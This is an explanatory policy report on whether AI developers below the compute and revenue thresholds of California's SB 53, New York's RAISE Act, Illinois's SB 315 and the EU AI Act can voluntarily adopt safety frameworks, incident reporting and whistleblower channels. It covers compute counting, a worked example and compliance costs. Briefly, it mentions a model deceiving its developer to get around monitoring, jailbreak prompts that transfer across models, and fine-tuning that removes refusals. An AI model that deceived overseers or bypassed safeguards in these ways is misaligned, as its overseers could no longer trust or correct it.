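# Voluntary adoption of frontier AI safety practices by companies below the legal thresholds

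## The three practices and the companies the law leaves out

Frontier AI safety practices are the routines that developers of the most capable AI models use to look for, limit, and disclose severe risks in those models. Most began as voluntary policies at a handful of large companies, and some are now required by law. On September 29, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and the European Union have passed similar rules.

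These laws target the largest AI developers. SB 53 applies only to developers that train models on a very large scale, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have large revenues. The Brookings analysis *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies covered at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company that trains only smaller models has no duties under SB 53 but may still choose to do what the law requires of its larger competitors. A customer or an investor may then have to judge how well it has done so.

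Such a company would mostly adopt a safety framework, incident reporting and a whistleblower channel. All three also appear in regimes outside California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international regimes, lists safety frameworks among the pillars of frontier AI governance and finds whistleblower protections in most of the regimes and incident reporting in many.

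### Training compute and open weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A total of 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, according to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators like the measure because it is easy to apply and because the models that take the most computation to train have generally been the most capable. But it is also crude, and a working group that Newsom convened concluded that compute works best as a first filter to pick out developers who may deserve a closer look. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted that passage when it revised the bill.

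An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so that anyone can download and run it. The working group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), gives Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples, and Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 as examples of closed models. Open weights help safety research because outside researchers can inspect them closely, but malicious users can access them just as easily. A developer can shut down a closed model that runs on its own servers, but once it releases a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines.

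### What each practice is

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a test shows one. SB 53 defines it more formally as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", where a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The company first describes how serious harm could happen, then the ability a model would need to make it possible, then the tests that would reveal that ability, and finally what it will do if the model passes them. Companies decide this beforehand so that they don't have to make up the rules in the week of a product launch.

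Magic, a small developer of coding models, is one example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the four dangers Magic's policy covers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and operate on their own, and help with biological weapons. Magic's threshold for biological weapons includes a model that would enable a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent. Magic committed to building detailed tests for all four dangers before deploying frontier coding models.

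METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. By METR's count, the framework of Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has none. It deals instead with risks such as malware, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. So a company can publish a framework without copying OpenAI or Google, though one with no thresholds gives outsiders less to check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued this when it wrote thresholds into the bill, saying that outside experts can run a model against the same threshold and see whether the developer reported the result accurately.

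Incident reporting means recording safety failures and near misses and telling an authority, the affected parties or the public about them. The best-known system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. It keeps reports confidential to encourage people to file them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that anyone designing such a system has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may file one, and who can read it.

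SB 53's answers to those questions are narrow. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as the theft of model weights that results in injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that reports voluntarily can include more kinds of incident, such as near misses. It has a practical reason to tell others what it finds, because the same weakness often exists in many models. Researchers have shown that a prompt that defeats one language model's safeguards can often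 be reused against others.

A whistleblower channel is a protected route by which staff can report safety concerns, anonymously if they choose. It is separate from whistleblower protection, the legal ban on punishing people who report. SB 53 applies that ban to every frontier developer, covering employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also provide a channel. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (September 2025), they must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give whoever reports a monthly update on the state of the investigation and what the company has done.

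A company needs its own reporting channel because much of general whistleblower law protects only people who report violations of the law. An employee who sees a manager release a model without the tests that company policy requires may have seen something dangerous but legal. *The California Report* raises this case. It matters more below the thresholds, because a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, while a smaller company that breaks a voluntary one may have violated only its own policy.

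### Why legislators exempted smaller companies

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 applied to any developer above a compute threshold, regardless of the company's size. The Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It took the figure from a proposal for transparency rules that the AI developer Anthropic had published that month. By September, after objections from industry, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. Frontier developers below it still had lighter duties, and the act did not cover models below the compute threshold.

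The record repeatedly cites two reasons for leaving out smaller companies: the burden on them and the lower risk from their models. The Legislature declared in the act that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic asked for exemptions for small developers whose models are unlikely to threaten national security or cause catastrophic harm, and it later told the Assembly that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

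The judgement about risk was contested from the start. Newsom had vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing partly that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a similar complaint about SB 53. They wanted the law to regulate models according to their risk rather than the size of their developer, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly influential model with a comparatively small organisation. These groups opposed the bill as drafted, so their support for regulating startups may deserve less weight. But the governor's own working group had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on company size. The committee's staff added that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model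 capable of catastrophic harm.

The Legislature itself declared in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may be needed then. The exemption therefore reflects a view about which companies can handle the paperwork and where the danger mostly lies now, not a finding that any particular small company's model is safe. The question of voluntary adoption arises because a company below the thresholds has to decide for itself how dangerous its model might be and what to do about it.

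A company below the thresholds would not be unusual in choosing to act. Most of the companies that SB 53 now binds had adopted frameworks before any law required them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical incidents that involve their smaller models, though this provision is addressed only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

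### Three positions on voluntary adoption

**Early adoption can help small companies.** Brookings expects transparency reports, risk assessments and governance procedures to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so startups "may find it advantageous" to adopt them voluntarily. The law firm Mintz gave founders the same advice in National Law Review's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025). It said that voluntary alignment can signal that a company is ready for institutional customers and investors, and that a startup without basic AI governance may be at a disadvantage when negotiating a contract or a sale.

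**Adoption imposes fixed costs on the companies least able to afford them.** Someone has to write the framework, run the tests and answer the reports, and much of that work does not shrink in proportion to the company's size. Brookings itself reports that some venture capital investors fear even indirect expectations, without a legal duty, will raise costs for the companies they fund.

**Promises that nobody enforces change little.** When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Some scholars call the likely result "transparency washing", meaning disclosure without substantive change. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* held that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, even where state law required it.

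There is little evidence for any of these positions. Brookings and Mintz offer forecasts, and neither names a contract that a startup won or lost over its safety documents. Mintz also advises the kind of company it was writing for. Brookings reports the investors' worry without giving a figure. Anthropic already followed most of what SB 53 requires, so a law that held its competitors to the same standard would require relatively little change from it. Its argument about competitive pressure may still be right, but it is about frontier laboratories. Smaller companies face different competitors and usually get much less public attention.

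### An illustrative company

A hypothetical company illustrates the choice. It has 60 staff, annual revenue of $20 million and one open-weight model, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP. Anyone may download the weights, but businesses pay the company for hosting, customisation and support. Its training compute is one-twentieth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and half of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Its revenue is one twenty-fifth of California's $500 million revenue threshold.

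For this company, a safety framework is mainly about what happens before release, because it can't recall the weights afterward. A capability threshold is useful only if someone tests the model against it before publication and has the authority to delay release. The company would probably learn of an incident through an email from a customer, such as one whose staff have found a prompt that makes the model write working malware. Someone then has to decide whether to log it, whether to warn the other customers, and whether to tell developers whose models may have the same flaw. If an engineer believes that the company skipped a test, an anonymous form may not conceal who reported it, since perhaps four people knew about the test.

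Any given cost takes up 25 times as large a share of the example company's revenue as it would of $500 million, which supports the fixed-cost objection to adoption. But the three practices differ in cost. A serious test for biological weapons risk needs specialists no matter who commissions it, while a reporting route for 60 people might need little more than an outside lawyer with a mailbox. Whether adoption brings in business depends on what the company's customers ask for, which its sales staff can find out. Open weights give outsiders an unusual way to check some unenforced promises, because anyone can download the model and run the published tests on it. But the weights don't show whether the company ran those tests before release or what it did with the results.

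## Finding out which legal duties apply, and what the thresholds miss

A company can be below one law's threshold and above another's. The example company, with $20 million in revenue and a model that took 5×10^24 FLOP to train, has no duties under SB 53. It probably has some in the European Union, where basic duties begin at around 10^23 FLOP, one-fiftieth of what the company used.

To find out which legal duties apply, a company has to work out how much compute went into each of its models, including any later training, and whether it started from someone else's model. It also has to know where people can obtain the model, and its combined revenue with its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner.

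### The thresholds in each law

California's tests in the table below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York's come from the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European entries follow the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ*. Both explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

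| Law and tier | Test | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model, incident reporting, staff protections | In force |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | Also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | Also a published safety framework and an anonymous reporting channel | In force |
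| New York RAISE Act | Same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Transparency report and incident reporting; large developers also publish a framework and file a disclosure statement | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tiers | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
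| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | As a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Since August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate a model below that | Also notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Same as above |
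| EU AI Act, modified model | The modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute | Basic duties for the modification only; all systemic-risk duties if the original model had that status | Same as above |

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, so a company can use one compute count for all three. The main addition in Illinois is an audit requirement. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

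Revenue matters only after a company has passed the compute threshold. A firm with $10 billion in sales is not a frontier developer if it has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. But a small laboratory that has trained such a model could move into the upper tier if a large company bought it, because the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue.

Older summaries of New York's law can mislead. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that defined a large developer partly as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul has since signed a final version. That version uses California's revenue test instead, which is less likely to cover a company that has raised and spent a lot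 of money but sold little.

The EU's lower tier is the one that matters for the example company. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU in the course of business is a provider, wherever they are based, and a free download counts as supply. The Commission exempts some open-weight models from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the model has a free and open-source licence and is not monetised. The example company charges for hosting, customisation and support, so it should get advice on the monetisation condition before relying on the exemption.

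The EU uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose, rather than as a strict limit. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below 10^23 can be if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance.

### Federal pre-emption and other changes

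Federal law could displace the state rules. DWT describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't repeal any state statute, but Congress could override the state laws by passing its own, or a court could strike one down. SB 53 includes a clause that withdraws it to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. A company close to 10^26 operations should therefore check for new federal legislation and court rulings before relying on the state entries in the table. A company far below that level would have the same duties without the state laws, including its European ones.

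The thresholds may also change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but that power was removed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California companies should therefore see a bill before a new threshold binds them. The European Commission can change the EU's systemic-risk threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so European changes may take less time.

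### Which companies are above the state threshold

The Institute for Law and AI found in January 2026 that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers. Brookings's estimate of five to eight covered companies is higher, probably because it includes companies that have likely passed the threshold without publishing their training compute. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but does not require companies to publish training compute.

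The January count is a minimum. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a developer stays covered if it later trains a smaller one. From 2027, New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with it. The list won't include frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, so customers will still have to ask a smaller supplier whether it is a frontier developer.

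### How to count training compute

SB 53 sets a number without a method for reaching it. The European Commission provides two, and either will do as a first estimate for the American laws too. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

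The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved on average. The Commission applies this formula to a model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

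Companies are more likely to make mistakes about which operations to count. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The company can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It can also leave out the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). For the 10^23 threshold, only operations that directly updated the parameters count.

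The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% if the company documents its assumptions. It expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run and keep tracking it afterward, because everything the developer later does to a model counts as part of the same model. The example company could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP without starting a new model, by using another 5×10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts) or generating private synthetic data. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it would pass it.

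### A worked example: Reflection AI's Beam

Beam is an open-weight language model from Reflection AI, a startup. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, reports that the weights became available on October 16, 2026, and that Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for any one token.

The estimate below assumes 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), followed by 28 days of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips. Anyone relying on the result should check those inputs against Reflection's technical report.

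Pretraining compute is the easier part to estimate. Each token is processed using only the active parameters, so the calculation is 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 7.2×10^25 FLOP, which is more than twenty times too high and far above the EU's threshold.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has to be estimated with the hardware method. The calculation assumes a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's Blackwell chips can reach at 16-bit precision. At that speed, 10,500 chips running for 28 days (about 2.4 million seconds) would perform about 6.4×10^25 operations. The actual total would have been lower, and it depends heavily on how much of the chips' arithmetic capacity sat idle. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts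 one token at a time, which leaves a lot of that capacity unused.

| Average utilisation | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total with pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4×10^24 | 9.7×10^24 |
| 30% | 1.9×10^25 | 2.2×10^25 |
| 50% | 3.2×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 |

The total crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at a utilisation of about 10.5%. An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation can't tell which side of the threshold Beam is on, although anything near the 50% in the Commission's examples would put it well above. Reflection should be able to tell from its logs, but it would also have to work out which operations count. The model's own attempts at tasks almost certainly do, because the rule includes whatever contributed to capabilities, but any chip time spent training separate scoring models does not. Private synthetic data from earlier stages would increase the total.

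If Beam was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Reflection could still argue that the model does not belong in the AI Act's systemic-risk category. The Act reserves that category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission will consider benchmark results as evidence. Reflection could cite Beam's result on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam scored 30, placing it tenth among open-weight models. Reflection would have to produce the evidence itself, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It could not base its case on safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there isn't one.

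The result is much clearer for the American threshold of 10^26. Even at 100% utilisation, the total under these assumptions would be about 6.7×10^25, so Beam alone would not make Reflection a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. Its next model might. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing, and the state definitions cover a company once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

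Reflection also shows that a company below the thresholds is not necessarily small. It has around 230 staff by FutureSearch's count, and investors valued it at $25 billion before their latest investment. The argument that safety practices cost too much for startups is much weaker for a company like this than for the example company.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

New York and Illinois follow SB 53 in adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations to pretrain its own model and another 3×10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

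The effect is less certain for a company that starts from someone else's model. Suppose the example company takes an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for legal work with 10^22 more. The fine-tuning adds 1/20,000 of the original compute, but the combined total is twice the threshold.

Under a broad reading of SB 53, the company that fine-tuned the model has trained a frontier model, because the model's compute total includes the original training run. The act refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same developer built it. Under a narrow reading, only the compute that the company itself used counts. The text better supports this reading, since the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The narrow reading also fits the Legislature's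 stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but the act doesn't expressly exclude the broad one. New York has copied California's definition of a frontier developer. Illinois defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold, and omits California's words about the person's past or intended use, so the narrow reading has somewhat less support there.

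A cautious company can limit its legal risk with little effort. With revenue of $20 million, it would be in the lower tier even on the broad reading. It would have to publish a short transparency report for each new model. A model card, the summary document that developers often publish with a release, meets that requirement if it contains the listed items. The company would also have duties on incidents and staff protections, and it could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It should ask a lawyer about the broad reading before it fine-tunes a very large model, because these duties would begin when it trains or releases the model.

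In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold would be about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, and the example company is far below it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that cannot find or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

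The substitute figure is much stricter for a very large original model. If a company knew that the original had taken 2×10^26 to train, its limit would be twenty times higher than the substitute, which is one-third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24. Estimating the original compute from the model's published size and training data is therefore worthwhile. Crossing the limit matters most when the original has systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company must then meet every systemic-risk obligation and notify the Commission, whereas for other models it only has to document its own changes and the data it added.

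### Whether low compute means low risk

A compute threshold is easy to apply and works before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. It also covers the models in which new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first, when defenders have had the least chance to prepare. A law that covers only those models may catch most new dangers while exempting hundreds of smaller developers.

But a model's risk depends on what it can do and who can use it, which compute doesn't measure directly. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Its examples include models for chess and weather forecasting that pass 10^23 FLOP but do only one thing. Missing a risky model matters more for safety than including a narrow one. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the EU's count leaves out the compute behind the larger model, so the small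 model can acquire some of its abilities while keeping a low official total. Fine-tuning creates a similar gap, because a short run can remove a model's trained refusals using far less than one-third of the original compute.

Estimates of how quickly dangerous abilities reach models outside the leading laboratories depend partly on how the gap is measured. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the gap on cyber tasks was four to seven months, but warned against generalising from that figure. OpenAI first treated one of its models as "High" in biology, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its own framework, in July 2025.

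Together, these figures suggest that exempt models could matter for safety. If open models lagged by the same amount in biology, some would have matched the ability of OpenAI's July 2025 model between November 2025 and February 2026. Beam's weights came out at least eight months after that. Open-weight developers also can't monitor users or cut off their access as OpenAI can, so the same ability may be riskier in an open model than in the closed model that had it first.

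Some of the calculation's assumptions may be false. Epoch's figure covers general ability and the institute's covers cyber tasks, so neither measures biological ability, which may depend more on specialised training data that a developer can choose to leave out. OpenAI also adopted the "High" label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

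More importantly for a company below the thresholds, the lag describes the best open models, which may have taken far more compute than the example company can afford. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP could be much further behind. Beam, which probably took two to seven times as much compute, ranked only tenth among open models. The lag therefore shows that models can be capable even if they are open or come from outside the largest laboratories, but not that a typical exempt model is dangerous.

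A capable open model that ranks tenth may also add little danger, because someone looking for help with a cyberattack could download one of the nine models above it instead. But a model that is mediocre overall can still be the best available at one dangerous task, especially if its developer trained it on specialised data. And if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes an excuse for the next. SB 53 partly rules out this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A frontier developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives the same answers.

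Updating the thresholds might not solve the problem, because they are meant to track the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of development. The EU similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. As the largest training runs grow, both approaches would tend to raise the thresholds. Meanwhile, more efficient training lets developers reach any fixed level of ability with less compute. Exempt models could therefore become both more numerous and more capable. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer because a better model has come out. The Commission can designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP, but only if they are equivalent to the most advanced models, so it may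 be unable to designate a model that is dangerous but no longer advanced.

The example company can answer most of its legal questions from its compute count, but very few of its safety questions. If its model is a general assistant that performs worse than several downloadable models on relevant tests, it probably adds little risk, and modest testing is reasonable. But if the company trains the same model on virology papers or working exploits, the FLOP count and general ranking are poor guides to the danger. The company would have to test the model's abilities in those areas directly before publishing the weights.

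## What adoption costs and what customers, investors and insurers pay for

Those tests take money and staff time, as do writing a safety framework and following up on reports. Published cost estimates range from under $10,000 to about $1.5 million, mostly because they cover different work. There is less evidence on what adoption earns, and much of it comes from companies that sell certificates or insurance.

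### Staff time and paperwork

The most detailed cost estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank, which wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft of the EU AI Act then under negotiation. That draft called for testing by the developer and by independent experts, technical documentation, and a quality management system (written procedures for keeping the work up to standard). The table gives the estimates for each model and their totals.

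| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal figure for the smaller model is based on five extra people working on it for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are specialist testers on about €425,000, a salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. These are San Francisco salaries, and European ones are usually a third to a half as high. But The Future Society assumed that the developer already had a testing team and counted only the additional work, so a company with no testers would have to spend more.

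Official estimates are much lower because they cover only the paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses two of them. Economists working for California estimated that a company's first privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. The US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed reporting rule for advanced models and computing clusters would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and cover no more than 15 companies, an average of at least 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

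Three trade groups told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart agrees that official estimates tend to be too low, but part of his evidence comes from asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their guesses for the federal rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours and are weak evidence of what real companies spend. The larger problem is that the officials assumed a company would already have something to report. Writing up existing test results might take a few hundred hours, but a company that doesn't test its models would have to run the tests first.

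### Tests and outside testers

Running a standard benchmark once costs little compared with a salary. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects prices for tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. But agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result requires repeated runs. Running every benchmark eight times would cost about $36,000 per model.

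Costs vary widely around these averages. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that some models cost thousands. A company that tests repeatedly during development pays each time. *EarlyEval* proposes saving money by stopping a run once its outcome is predictable.

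Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, not the ability to cause severe harm. RE-Bench, which METR built to test whether models can do AI research, is closer to what a safety framework needs, since automated AI research is one of the four dangers in Magic's policy. Running it once costs $140 to $840 in chip time. These prices exclude laboratory work and trials with human participants, which a serious biological assessment may need, so the example company would have to get quotes for those.

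Specialised models can also need tests that nobody has built yet. Cisco created its own benchmark for its open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built around zero-days, serious software flaws that are not yet public. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Buying information about one flaw could use up a small company's entire budget for outside testing.

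The Future Society's estimate of about €101,000 is the best available starting point for the cost of a more ordinary outside evaluation. Academics and non-profits did much of this work in 2023, so The Future Society talked to experts and looked at other regulated industries to estimate what a mature market would charge.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a shared connection that limits how much they can run. An open-weight developer like the example company has an advantage here because it could give a tester the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The tester would then need its own chips, but it wouldn't have to compete with others for access.

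Some of these costs may fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. But *The Price of Progress* finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has so far been rising, even as the price of using a model falls.

### Security and delayed releases

The cost of security depends heavily on what the company already has. Rinehart reports that California estimated the first-year statewide costs of its privacy rules at about $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits and $207 million for risk assessments. Those audits protect personal data, not model weights, but the estimates suggest that security can cost far more than paperwork. The example company has less to protect than a closed developer because it gives its weights away and only has to secure them until release.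 Its hosting business still has to protect customers' data.

A delayed release costs the company whatever the new model would have earned in the meantime. If a new model would increase the example company's monthly revenue of about $1.7 million by 5%, each month of delay would cost it about $83,000 in sales. If the three months of internal testing in The Future Society's estimate all took place after training, the delay would cost $250,000, which is more than the outside evaluation. The company can avoid much of this cost by testing partly trained versions of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a model can cause harm before it is released.

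### The fixed-cost objection

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) presents the position of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and speaks for what it calls "Little Tech". Appenzeller and Perault argue that large platforms have lawyers and accountants to handle complex rules, while a startup has to pay for the same work out of its budget for building and selling a product. They expect this to make the market more concentrated and leave consumers with fewer choices. They prefer legal thresholds based on revenue, since a company with enough revenue can afford to hire the people it needs.

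The Future Society called the costs negligible, but by its own estimates they are proportionally higher for developers of smaller models. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as one trained with 10^24, but its estimated compliance cost is only about 70% higher. As a share of total investment, compliance costs the smaller model's developer 19 times as much.

The 1.34% figure may not be right for a small developer. The Future Society divided the cost by an investment of about €61 million, of which €41 million was a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff in 2022, but the example company has only 60 employees. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an earlier draft of the California bill, cites an estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in mid-2024. In proportion, the example company's run would have cost $3.5 million, and a $600,000 safety programme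 would add 17% to that.

But Appenzeller and Perault themselves estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in research, data preparation and failed attempts. If that were true of the example company, its model would have cost $35 million in total, and the same safety programme would add less than 2%. The burden on a small developer therefore looks very different when compared with a training run, a whole research programme or a year's revenue. Revenue is probably the most useful comparison for a company that must pay for the safety programme every year.

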